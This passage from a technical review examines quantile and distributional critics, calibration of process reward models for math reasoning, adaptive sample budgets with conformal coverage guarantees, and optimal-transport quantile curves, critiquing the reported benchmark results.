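*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a training method whose critic has outputs at 200 quantile levels. It adds several terms to the quantile loss to shape the two ends of the predicted distribution, for example by keeping the lower end compact. It uses the smoothed pinball loss, so with small rewards the outputs may be closer to expectiles than to quantiles. The policy model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on rewards from majority votes among its own answers, and many of those rewards were wrong.

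After training on science questions, the model averaged 39.6% over seven benchmarks in science and mathematics, against 37.3% with an ordinary PPO critic. After training on mathematics, the figures were 39.7% and 34.7%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the control on the ends of the distribution, the science-trained model's average fell to 36.4%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Cutting the number of levels from 200 to 50 reduced that average to 37.0%.

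*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, February 2026), from the same group, drops fixed quantile levels. Its critic learns a flow that turns random numbers step by step into samples from the distribution of rewards. The paper reports an average of 40.3% after science training, compared again with 37.3% for PPO. A distributional loss alone gave 36.6%, adding the flow raised this to 38.3%, and extra terms for risk and consistency accounted for the rest of the gain.

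In both ablations, a plain distributional critic scored slightly lower on average than a critic with one output. The gap is weak evidence because it depends on one small benchmark. In both cases, the distributional critic did 6.7 percentage points worse on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Across seven benchmarks, that lowers the average by almost a point, more than the whole gap. Without AIME, the plain distributional critics are level with PPO or slightly ahead. These experiments support only the package of extra terms, which the three-head PRM does not have.

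Other quantile critics have done well, but the published summaries do not show how much the quantile loss contributed. *DisPPO* (2026) reports gains over strong existing methods in mathematics, database queries and tool use. *Beyond Scalar Critics* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) reports a 24.1% improvement over PPO with a critic that predicts categories and quantiles together. That method also changes how the policy model uses the predictions, so the gain has several possible sources.

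*Start Classifying* (August 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of outputs because it changes only what the critic predicts and keeps the rest of PPO fixed. The baseline critic outputs one number and is trained with squared error. A two-category critic is trained with cross-entropy to predict right or wrong, much like an ordinary PRM. The other three critics divide a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 into 101 bins and predict a probability for each. They differ in the target, which can put all its weight on one bin, split it between two neighbouring bins, or spread it over two or three bins in the shape of a narrow bell curve (HL-Gauss). In every case PPO receives a single number, which for the binned critics is the mean of the predicted distribution.

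The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of competition problems. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

| Critic | Average accuracy | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two categories | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| 101 bins, all weight on one | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| 101 bins, weight on two neighbours | 17.55% | 45.00% |
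| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

Spreading the target over neighbouring bins helped, but adding outputs alone did not, since the critic with all the target's weight on one bin had the lowest average accuracy.

*Start Classifying* also measures calibration directly, on 7,680 prefixes from AIME 2024 with 256 rollouts each, or about two million completions. HL-Gauss's Brier score was 19% lower than the squared-error critic's, and its ECE was 18% lower. The gap in Brier score was widest for prefixes with a success probability above 0 but below 0.5, where HL-Gauss scored 0.121 and the squared-error critic scored 0.296. The squared-error critic overestimated prefixes that were likely to fail, as untuned PRMs typically do.

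That critic was trained on its own policy model's results, so training on the right model's outcomes does not guarantee calibration, and the choice of output can matter. A critic's task is harder than a PRM's because its policy model keeps changing during training. Both critics estimate the mean, so the improvement cannot come from predicting a different statistic. A fair test of the quantile loss for PRMs would need to compare it with both a smoothed, binned head and the ordinary single output. *Start Classifying* has no quantile critic among its five.

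## Choosing the number of samples from a lower quantile

The 0.1 head exists to set sample budgets. Before the policy model writes anything, a program passes the question to the PRM and uses the 0.1 head's output to calculate how many solutions to request. It requests a few for questions the policy model will probably solve and many for those it will probably get wrong. Park and colleagues call this instance-adaptive scaling (IAS).

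### From a success probability to a number of samples

If one solution is correct with probability p, then N independent solutions are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The program wants at least one correct solution with some target probability C, so it needs

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives N · log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − C). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

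N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

The program rounds the right-hand side up to a whole number. The table gives the results for C = 0.99.

| p | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 16.01 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 43.7 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 89.8 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 458.2 | 459 |

When p is small, N is roughly 4.6/p, so halving p doubles the number of samples. An error of 0.05 in the estimate therefore changes N far more for hard questions than for easy ones. If p is 0.05 but the estimate is 0.10, the program requests 46 samples too few. If p is 0.85 but the estimate is 0.90, it requests one too few. Raising the target C from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the formula's result for every p.

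### Why the mean gives too few samples

Suppose a PRM cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of question, one with p = 0.1 and the other with p = 0.9. The mean is 0.5, which gives 7 samples for a target success rate of 99%. Seven samples nearly always include a correct solution for the easy questions but do so only 52% of the time for the hard ones, so the overall rate is about 76%.

The 0.1-quantile of this group is 0.1, which gives 44 samples per question. This meets the target for both kinds of question, but each easy question gets 42 more samples than it needs. A rule that averages the chance of success over both possibilities, like the one Ma and colleagues use with many quantiles, would give 38 samples.

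*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. Using each problem's measured success rate lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### The cap of 64

The formula can give hundreds of samples, so Park and colleagues cap the number at 64. With C = 0.99, every question with a low estimate below about 0.069 gets 64 samples. These include a correct solution 96% of the time for p = 0.05, but only 47% of the time for p = 0.01. Rollout noise makes more questions reach the cap, because it can push the output of the 0.1 head towards 0 even for questions with p = 0.25, which need only 17 samples.

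A question that the policy model can never solve also gets 64 samples. Park and colleagues concede that this may be optimistic and mention two alternatives: answering "I don't know" or passing the question to a more capable model. *SAFER* (2025) takes the first option. It uses held-out questions to find the smallest budget that keeps the risk of missing every acceptable answer below a chosen limit, and it abstains if the risk is too high even with the largest allowed budget.

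The new heads only set the budget. The original PRM still chooses among the solutions.

### Two versions for beam search

In beam search, the program can recalculate the budget as the solutions grow. Park and colleagues' ordinary search keeps K = 8 prefixes and samples M = 8 continuations of each, which gives 64 candidates per round. IAS reduces either M or K.

IAS-of-M keeps all 8 prefixes and reduces the number of continuations. It takes the lowest of the eight low estimates, calculates N from it, divides by 8 and rounds up. If the lowest estimate is 0.3, the formula gives 12.9, so each prefix gets 2 continuations and the round has 16 candidates. If the lowest estimate is 0.1, each prefix gets 6 continuations and the round has 48 candidates.

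IAS-of-K always writes 8 continuations per prefix but keeps fewer prefixes. It sorts the candidates by their low estimates, from highest to lowest, and keeps the top k, where k is the smallest number for which the k-th estimate requires no more than 8k samples. Suppose the two highest estimates are 0.30 and 0.28. An estimate of 0.30 requires 12.9 samples, more than the 8 that one prefix provides. An estimate of 0.28 requires 14.0, and two prefixes provide 16, so IAS-of-K keeps two.

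Park and colleagues prove that both versions reach the target C if the estimates are true lower bounds and a perfect reward model picks the final answer. Their proof assumes that every continuation is an independent attempt that runs to a final answer. Beam search abandons most of its continuations in the next round, so the procedure they tested has fewer chances to reach a correct answer than the one in the proof.

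### A guarantee of 0.89

For best-of-N without a cap, Park and colleagues prove that IAS succeeds with probability at least

C(1 − τ̃),

where τ̃ is an upper limit on the share of questions whose true p lies below the head's output. With C = 0.99 and τ̃ = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.891. For at least 90% of questions, the estimate is no higher than p, so the program requests at least as many samples as it needs and succeeds with probability 0.99 or more. The proof counts the other 10% as complete failures, which is pessimistic. If p is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, the program requests 21 samples, and these still include a correct solution 89% of the time.

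Nothing in the pinball loss ensures that a trained head is too high for only 10% of new questions. To get such a limit, Park and colleagues turn to a method by Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. It corrects a fitted quantile with data that the model did not see in training. For a lower quantile it works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a calibration part.
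2. Fit the quantile model on the training part.
3. For each calibration example, subtract the true value from the predicted quantile. A positive result means that the prediction was too high.
4. Sort these errors and choose one near the 90th percentile, slightly higher to allow for the limited number of examples.
5. Subtract the chosen error from every future prediction.

With nine calibration questions, the chosen error is the largest of the nine. If a new question comes from the same population, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new question's error exceeds the other nine with a probability of at most 1/10. This bound holds however bad the quantile model is, although a bad model needs a large correction. If the largest error is 0.15, the correction lowers a prediction of 0.30 to 0.15 and raises the number of samples from 13 to 29.

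Romano and colleagues tested the correction on 11 datasets, using intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Intervals from ordinary quantile networks contained 88.5% on average, and the corrected ones contained 90.05%. Romano and colleagues also cite work in which quantile network intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained well below 50% under some training settings.

Park and colleagues use the method in their proof but leave the outputs of their head unchanged. They prove only that the guarantee holds for some τ̃ of at least 0.1 that depends on the held-out data. They do not report its value, so 0.89 is the best case. If the head's outputs were too high for 30% of questions, the guarantee would drop to 0.69.

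### What the guarantee assumes

In Park and colleagues' best-of-N tests on MATH500, none of the six policy models reached an accuracy of 0.89 with IAS. The highest accuracy with the Qwen PRM was 0.857, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.462. The guarantee assumes a selector that always picks a correct solution if there is one, but real PRMs often pick a wrong solution instead.

Iyengar calculates how much a less reliable selector can lower accuracy. Suppose p is 0.1, and a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Since wrong solutions are nine times as common, half of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the program returns an accepted solution at random, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, even though 44 samples include a correct solution 99% of the time. A program that returns the highest-scoring solution has a similar limit, which depends on what fraction of the very highest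 scores belong to correct solutions.

Measured limits on the benefit of extra samples can be just as severe. Iyengar reports that, with enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct finds a correct solution to 98% of MATH problems, but choosing the most common answer stays near 43% accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that selection with a reward model stopped improving before 100 samples. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalized wrong code that passes its tests and found that returns from extra samples soon diminished and then turned negative. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and on the hard ones that remain, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong.

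The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of samples. Its argument fails for every question that needs more than the cap of 64, and most AIME questions reach that cap.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one collection meet this requirement. AIME questions are much harder than the MATH questions used for fine-tuning, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

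Even within MATH, nearly all of the head's training examples are partial solutions, whereas best-of-N needs accurate estimates for bare questions, which have no steps yet. If a typical solution has 20 steps, bare questions make up at most about one example in twenty. A head could have 90% coverage over all examples and still give estimates that are too high for almost every bare question. Calibration for best-of-N should use only bare questions, with one example per question.

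The proof also needs exact success probabilities for the held-out questions, and eight rollouts give only rough ones.

Finally, the coverage is an average over questions. Guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard, and the head's estimate is too high for 10 of the hard questions and none of the easy ones. Its coverage is 90% overall but only 50% on hard questions, where overestimates do the most damage. Park and colleagues write their theorem as a probability given the particular test question, which suggests a guarantee for each question, but their proof supports only the average.

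A method that guaranteed coverage for every question would be useless here. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) recounts the known result that such a method must give trivial predictions when inputs vary continuously. The trivial lower bound for a success probability is 0, and with that bound the formula gives an infinite number of samples.

### Best-of-N results

Park and colleagues tested IAS with C = 0.99 and the 0.1-quantile head. The table compares it with always drawing 64 samples, using the Qwen PRM. The budget is the average number of samples drawn, divided by 64.

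| Policy model | MATH500, 64 samples | MATH500, IAS | Budget | AIME, 64 samples | AIME, IAS | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
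| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, IAS used 23% to 64% of the budget and lost 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 64 samples raised accuracy by 5.5 points over a single attempt, and IAS lost almost a third of that gain. For Llama-3.2-1B and R1-Qwen-7B, it kept more than 90% of the gain.

IAS used more samples on harder problems, as intended. On MATH, where difficulty levels run from 1 to 5, it used about four times as many samples on level 5 as on level 1. On AIME it barely reduced the number of samples, which is reasonable for such hard questions.

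The tables compare IAS only with fixed budgets of 1 and 64 samples. For Qwen-2.5-7B, IAS drew 15 samples per question on average, so the natural comparison is with 15 samples for every question. If accuracy has nearly levelled off by then, this fixed budget could do about as well without a fine-tuned PRM. IAS could also be compared with simple stopping rules. *ATEST* (2026) describes several that stop sampling once the answers agree, and these need no PRM to set the budget. It also points out that the number of samples doesn't fully determine energy use or delay, which can differ greatly for the same samples depending on how the hardware runs them.

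### Budgets from uncalibrated scores

With the original Qwen PRM's scores, IAS allocated about 1.04 samples per question on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME, so its accuracy was almost the same as with a single attempt. In MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, Park says that trusting current PRMs would reduce the budget "too aggressively".

A budget of one sample requires a score of at least 0.99, so the PRM must have given nearly every bare question a score that high. This makes sense if the score represents correctness, because a question without steps contains no mistakes. The budgets were also identical for all six policy models, since the PRM scored the same text each time. Ma and colleagues likewise found that budgets from uncalibrated scores barely changed when the target C varied.

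The original Qwen score is thus an easy baseline to beat. Math-Shepherd's PRM is a harder one, because its original scores led to about 5.5 samples per question on MATH500. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the original scores gave 75.2% accuracy, while the calibrated head gave 74.1% with more samples. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with 84.4% for the original scores and 83.5% for the calibrated head. Calibration helped Llama-3.2-1B most, raising its accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but it also raised the average number of samples from 5.5 to 41.

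With the ReasonEval PRM, drawing more samples often lowered accuracy. R1-Llama-8B solved 67.3% of MATH500 problems with one attempt, 61.4% with IAS and 53.0% with 64 samples. Park and colleagues attribute this to ReasonEval's weakness at choosing among solutions. Adjusting the number of samples cannot fix that weakness, but using fewer samples reduces the loss of accuracy.

### R1-Qwen-7B on AIME

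In the table, R1-Qwen-7B solved 26.67% of the AIME questions with 64 samples but only 17.95% with IAS, which used 96% as many samples. The difference is about five questions out of 60.

The smaller budget can explain less than half of this. Suppose the policy model generates 64 solutions and the program uses only the first N. The solution with the highest PRM score among the 64 is equally likely to be in any position, so it is among the first N with probability N/64. The returned answer changes only if that solution is missing. Since N/64 averages 96.35%, it should change for no more than 3.65% of questions, or about two. Chance or some difference in the set-up must account for the other three.

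Chance is a plausible explanation because the numbers of trials appear to differ. Park and colleagues averaged the IAS results over 100 trials per question. They don't say how many trials they ran for the fixed budget, but its accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of questions (here 16 of 60), as expected from a single run. At this accuracy, a single run has a standard error of up to about three questions.

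Other rows support this reading. For Llama-3.2-1B, IAS used all 64 samples on every question, as the fixed budget did, but solved one question where the fixed budget solved none. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the gap is reversed, with IAS seven points ahead. Averaged over the six policy models, accuracy on AIME was 12.8% with the fixed budget and 11.5% with IAS. Repeating the fixed-budget runs with new solutions would show whether any real loss of accuracy remains.

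### Beam-search results

The next table gives accuracy with beam search and the Qwen PRM. The figures in brackets are the number of generations as a share of the number used in the ordinary search.

| Policy model | MATH500, fixed | IAS-of-K | IAS-of-M | AIME, fixed | IAS-of-K | IAS-of-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.6% | 51.8% (90%) | 53.2% (99%) | 1.7% | 1.7% (104%) | 1.7% (106%) |
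| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | 65.0% (53%) | 67.4% (67%) | 3.3% | 6.7% (26%) | 5.0% (52%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.6% | 78.4% (55%) | 81.0% (60%) | 13.3% | 13.3% (50%) | 16.7% (61%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.8% | 85.4% (53%) | 85.6% (58%) | 21.7% | 15.0% (65%) | 18.3% (74%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 83.2% (36%) | 85.4% (40%) | 13.3% | 20.0% (42%) | 30.0% (52%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 82.8% | 84.6% (33%) | 87.4% (37%) | 13.3% | 20.0% (36%) | 31.7% (45%) |

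Each figure comes from a single run. Searching after every step would have taken more than 200 hours per experiment, so Park and colleagues searched only after every fifth step, or about five times per solution. Each AIME question accounts for 1.7 points of accuracy.

The project page claims a reduction in computation of up to 75%. That figure matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, where IAS-of-K used 26% of the generations and solved four questions instead of two. On MATH500, the reduction for the four models without R1 training ranged from 1% to 47%, and accuracy stayed within about two points of the ordinary search.

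The R1 models behaved differently. On MATH500, R1-Llama-8B improved from 70.2% to 85.4% while using 40% as many generations, a gain far too large to be chance on 500 questions. The ordinary search barely beat the model's 67.3% from a single attempt. Perhaps the PRM gives some flawed steps high scores, and a search with 64 candidates per round is more likely to select one than a search with 16. The results with ReasonEval, the poorest selector of the three PRMs, fit this explanation. On 100 MATH problems, R1-Llama-8B solved 35% with the ordinary search and 83% with IAS-of-M.

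If this is right, IAS helped the R1 models mainly by generating fewer candidates, and an ordinary search with a smaller M might have helped them as much. Park and colleagues do not report such a search. A result with Math-Shepherd's PRM is harder to explain this way. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, R1-Qwen-7B solved three with the ordinary search and ten with IAS-of-K, which used 99% as many generations.

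### A higher or lower quantile

The quantile level determines how cautious the sample budget is. The ten indistinguishable prefixes from the earlier example, with success probabilities from 0.05 to 0.90, now serve as ten questions. The table shows how many samples each estimate gives and how often they include a correct solution, averaged over the ten questions.

| Estimate used | Value | Samples | At least one correct |
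|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at τ = 0.9 | 0.85 | 3 | 69% |
| Mean | 0.45 | 8 | 85% |
| Median (τ = 0.5) | 0.35 | 11 | 89% |
| Quantile at τ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 64 (capped) | 99.6% |

Going from 3 samples to 11 adds 20 percentage points, and the next 53 samples add only 11 points. With an imperfect selector, the last samples would usually add even less to accuracy. The 0.1 head is the right choice for someone who insists on the target C, but the median gives most of the benefit with about a sixth of the samples.

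Park and colleagues compared the three heads on best-of-N and chose τ = 0.1 because its accuracy was consistently strong, though even τ = 0.9 often gave reasonably high accuracy with far fewer samples. They also varied C from about 0.12 to 0.993 and found no best setting, because accuracy tended to keep rising with the number of samples. They chose C = 0.99 as a reasonable compromise.

Ma and colleagues later tested eleven quantile levels with C fixed at 0.99. Their quantile model is a single linear layer on the PRM's hidden states, simpler than Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME dropped sharply at levels above 0.8, which they attribute to poorly calibrated estimates at the upper end. But even perfectly calibrated estimates at these levels would be too high for more than 80% of questions and lead to small budgets, so accuracy should fall somewhat on a hard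 benchmark.

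## Learning the whole quantile curve with optimal transport

In May 2026, Ma and colleagues published an alternative to quantile heads, using the eleven-level model that lost accuracy at high quantile levels as a baseline. They object that quantile heads can cross and that their levels are fixed before training, so a PRM with heads for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 cannot supply a 0.05-quantile later. Their method learns one rising curve for each prefix, which gives an estimate of the success probability at any quantile level between 0 and 1.

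### How two heads come to cross

Suppose the hidden state were a single number x. Before the sigmoid, the head for τ = 0.4 computes x − 0.2 and the head for τ = 0.5 computes 0.8x. At x = 0 they output 0.45 and 0.50, in the right order. At x = 1 both output 0.69, and at x = 2 they output 0.86 and 0.83, in the wrong order. The last pair means that 40% of similar prefixes have a success probability of 0.86 or less, while 50% have one of 0.83 or less. The share between 0.83 and 0.86 would have to be −10%, which is impossible.

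Both formulas may fit well where most training prefixes lie, say between x = −1 and x = 1. But each head's slope comes from its own term of the loss, and a small difference in slope is enough to reverse the order of the heads' predictions further out. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that fitting many quantile levels separately to data with a complicated spread can produce at least one crossing in more than 80% of observations.

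### Sorting and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs, which turns 0.86 and 0.83 into 0.83 and 0.86. In *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) proved that the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original. If the true quantiles are 0.80 and 0.86, sorting reduces the errors from 0.06 and 0.03 to 0.03 and 0. Another option is to replace both outputs with their average, but sorting did significantly better in a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues.

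Sorting the estimates lowers the quantile loss below the minimum that the model's formulas can reach, because the sorted outputs fall outside what those formulas can produce. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) states this result for any number of quantile levels. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the quantile loss, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the original outputs have the lowest loss the formulas can reach.

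Developers can also design the network so that its quantiles cannot cross. In *Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values* (2023), a network predicts the lowest quantile and then a non-negative amount to add for each higher one. For success probabilities, the addition should come before the sigmoid so that the results stay below 1. If the lowest head computes −1.0 and the increments are 0.8 and 1.2, the three values are −1.0, −0.2 and 1.0, which the sigmoid converts to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.73. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) instead adds a term to the loss that penalizes crossing.

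Any of these would keep the three heads in order, or nearly in order, with little downside. Fixed levels also aren't very restrictive, because a program can interpolate between the heads at 0.1 and 0.5 to estimate the 0.3-quantile, although it can't interpolate below 0.1. Implicit quantile networks, which came out of the work on Atari games, take the level as an input and train on random levels, so one network can estimate the quantile at any level. Their basic design doesn't prevent the estimated quantiles from crossing.

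### Moving levels onto success rates

Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In one dimension, if the cost is the squared distance, the best plan keeps the points in order. Suppose points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 must move to 0, 0.25 and 0.875. Moving them in order gives a total cost of 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.0056, or about 0.108. Sending 0.2 to 0.25 and 0.5 to 0 instead raises the total to 0.258. In general, if a is below b and c is below d, sending a to d and b to c adds 2(b − a)(d − c) to the total compared with keeping the order.

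Here the starting points are quantile levels, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the destinations are the success rates of similar prefixes. A tenth of the levels lie at or below 0.1. The map preserves order, so a tenth of the success rates lie at or below the value it assigns to 0.1, which makes that value the 0.1-quantile. The same holds for every level, so the transport map is the quantile function, Q(τ).

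To learn such a map, Ma and colleagues use a theorem by Yann Brenier. As *Optimal transport mapping via input convex neural networks* (2019) explains, the best map under squared distance is the gradient of a convex function, provided the starting distribution has a density. In one dimension, the gradient is the slope, and the slope of a convex function never decreases. If a network represents a convex function g of the level, its slope g′ can therefore serve as the quantile curve, and the quantiles cannot cross whatever the network's weights are.

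Suppose the true curve for some prefix is Q(τ) = τ², which gives a median of 0.25 and a 0.9-quantile of 0.81. The network then has to learn g(τ) = τ³/3, whose slope is τ².

A network is convex in its input if the weights connecting its hidden layers are non-negative and its activation functions are convex and never decrease. *Point Cloud Classification via Deep Set Linearized Optimal Transport* (2024) notes that such networks can approximate any convex function. The PRM needs a different curve for each prefix, so the network must also take the hidden state as an input, but it need not be convex in that state. This design is called a partially input-convex network.

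*Supervised Training of Conditional Monge Maps*, by Bunne, Krause and Cuturi, used partially input-convex networks to predict how drugs change a population of cells, with the drug as the additional input. Ma and colleagues replace the drug with the PRM's hidden state. A small network first compresses the hidden state, because training directly on its thousands of numbers can be unstable.

### Two networks with opposing losses

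Training needs a second convex network, f. Let u be a level drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the standard form of the method, the two networks minimise

loss of g = average of [f(g′(u)) − u · g′(u)]

loss of f = average of f(p̃) − average of f(g′(u)).

For a fixed f, the best output z at level u is the one where the slope f′(z) equals u. So f′ converts success rates into levels, and g′ converts levels back into success rates. The loss of f falls when f is low at the measured success rates and high at the values that g′ produces, and this drives training until the two distributions match. At that point f′ is the share of success rates at or below z, which is F(z), and g′ is its inverse, the quantile function. In the example with Q(τ) = τ², f′(0.25) is 0.5 and g′(0.5) is 0.25. (The loss that Ma and colleagues print for f has g in its first term, which must be a misprint, because f could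 then reduce its loss without limit.)

This objective is closely related to the pinball loss. For a prediction z and an outcome y, the pinball loss can be written as

max(0, z − y) − τ(z − y).

The average of max(0, z − y) over the outcomes y is a convex function of z with slope F(z), and f has to learn this function. Once f is fully trained, g therefore minimises the expected pinball loss, up to a constant. In one dimension, optimal transport is quantile regression in which a second network, f, learns the average over outcomes.

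A developer could get the same curve more simply by training a network whose output always rises with τ, using the ordinary pinball loss and random values of τ. This would avoid training two networks against each other. Bunne and colleagues call partially input-convex networks notoriously difficult to train. Uscidda and Cuturi (2023), in *The Monge Gap*, list further problems with convex networks, including the many constraints on their weights. According to *Conditional Neural Optimal Transport for Predicting Cellular Phenotypes from Molecular Structure* (2026), the training is delicate and can become unstable in high dimensions. A success probability is a single number, so high dimensions are not a concern here, but the optimal transport method still has two opposing losses.

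Ma and colleagues limit the size of each training step, update f less often than g, and choose learning rates and layer sizes separately for different models.

Ma and colleagues describe the starting distribution as the PRM's uncalibrated scores, given the hidden state. This is puzzling because the hidden state determines the score, so each prefix has only one, and no map can spread a single point over a range of success rates. Brenier's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the starting distribution to have a density. The construction works if the starting points are quantile levels between 0 and 1. The program probably uses these, since Ma and colleagues evaluate the curve at such levels.

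The convex design keeps the quantiles in order but, unlike a sigmoid, does not keep them between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues extend their calibration bins slightly beyond this range to avoid clipping predictions, which suggests that some predictions fall outside it.

### A budget from the whole curve

IAS with quantile heads reads one low quantile and calculates the number of samples from it. Ma and colleagues use the whole curve. They read the predicted success probability at M levels, p₁ to p_M, and choose the smallest N for which

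(1/M) · Σ [1 − (1 − p_m)ᴺ] ≥ C.

The left-hand side is the chance that N samples include a correct solution, averaged over the possible values of p. In the earlier case where p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 and C is 0.99, this rule gives 38 samples instead of 44. With 37 samples, the average is 0.9899, just below the target. With 38, the chance is 98.2% for questions where p is 0.1 and almost 100% for those where p is 0.9.

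The saving can be larger. For the ten success probabilities from 0.05 to 0.90, the averaging rule gives 47 samples, whereas the 0.1-quantile of 0.05 gives 90 before the cap. But the averaging rule can also require more samples. If 5% of similar questions have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0.5, the 0.1-quantile is 0.5 and the program requests only 7 samples. These include a correct solution 95% of the time. The averaging rule would give 161 samples, nearly all of them because of the 5% of questions with p = 0.01.

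The lowest part of the curve therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on the choice of levels. In their calibration tests, Ma and colleagues use 11 levels from 0 to 1. If the budget rule uses the same levels with C = 0.99, any question whose lowest value is below about 0.034 gets the maximum of 64 samples, even if the other ten values are all 0.9. That lowest value is the quantile at level 0, the smallest success probability considered possible, and training data provide little information about it.

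The averaging rule does not require optimal transport. It could also be applied to the outputs of eleven quantile heads, sorted if necessary, but Ma and colleagues do not report that combination. Their plots of accuracy against budget use the averaging rule for transport and the 0.1-quantile for the baseline, so the comparison varies the budget rule as well as the method. In a separate test, they used a single quantile from each method, with C fixed at 0.99. For R1-Qwen-7B, transport had higher accuracy at every quantile level.

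Ma and colleagues tested the averaging rule at ten values of C from 0.5 to 0.999, averaging the results over 100 trials. With the Qwen PRM, accuracy rose steadily with the budget, and the strongest policy models came close to their highest accuracy on MATH500 with about 10% of the maximum budget, or six samples per question. The uncalibrated PRM's budgets hardly varied, so its accuracy stayed flat. This confirms that the new estimates can set a range of budgets. Here too, the natural baseline would be a fixed budget, such as six samples per question.

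Ma and colleagues also say that their method recognises AIME questions as unsolvable for Llama-3.2-1B and avoids wasting samples on them. Their formulas imply the opposite, because they assign the maximum budget when the estimate is close to zero.

### Results with three PRMs

The table shows the change in Brier score relative to the uncalibrated PRM, averaged over the six policy models that Park and colleagues used. "Linear quantiles" is the eleven-level baseline.

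| PRM | MATH500, transport | MATH500, linear quantiles | AIME, transport | AIME, linear quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 43.6% better | 24.7% better | 65.9% better | 46.9% better |
| ReasonEval | 18.0% better | 21.4% better | 43.8% better | 36.3% better |
| Math-Shepherd | 5.8% better | 15.8% worse | 52.2% worse | 62.4% worse |

With the Qwen PRM, the advantage of transport comes almost entirely from the four policy models without R1 training. Their average Brier score on AIME is 0.160 with transport and 0.302 with linear quantiles. For the two R1 models, the average is 0.293 with transport and 0.288 with linear quantiles.

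Both methods made Math-Shepherd's PRM considerably worse on AIME, and which of the two did better depends on how one averages the results. Ma and colleagues average the percentage changes, which favours transport because it did so well on Llama-3.2-1B. The plain average of the six Brier scores is 0.331 for transport and 0.324 for linear quantiles, against 0.217 for the uncalibrated PRM. Each method beats the other on three of the six models.

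Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the PRM ranks solutions and is sensitive to changes in problem type. Both limitations matter because they fitted the curves to ordinary competition problems and then applied them to AIME.

### A weak quantile baseline

The baseline applies a linear layer to stored hidden states, without the low-rank corrections that the three-head model of Park and colleagues uses to change its hidden states. The transport method reads the same stored states through networks that can represent nonlinear relationships. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the transport loss from the effect of using a more flexible model.

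Two of the eleven levels, 0 and 1, contribute almost nothing to the loss. At τ = 0 the loss doesn't penalize underestimates, so an output of 0 always gives zero loss, as does an output of 1 at τ = 1.

The way calibration is measured also favours transport. Ma and colleagues compute the Brier score and the ECE from the mean of the transport curve but from the median of the linear quantiles, and the mean minimises the Brier score. They could have averaged the baseline's eleven outputs instead of taking the median.

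The weighted quantile loss avoids this problem because it compares both methods at the same eleven levels. With the Qwen PRM, transport's loss is 37.3% lower than the linear layer's on MATH500 and 34.2% lower on AIME. The linear layer was trained to minimise this loss, and the MATH500 figures include questions it was trained on, so such a large gap suggests that the layer was too simple or poorly trained.

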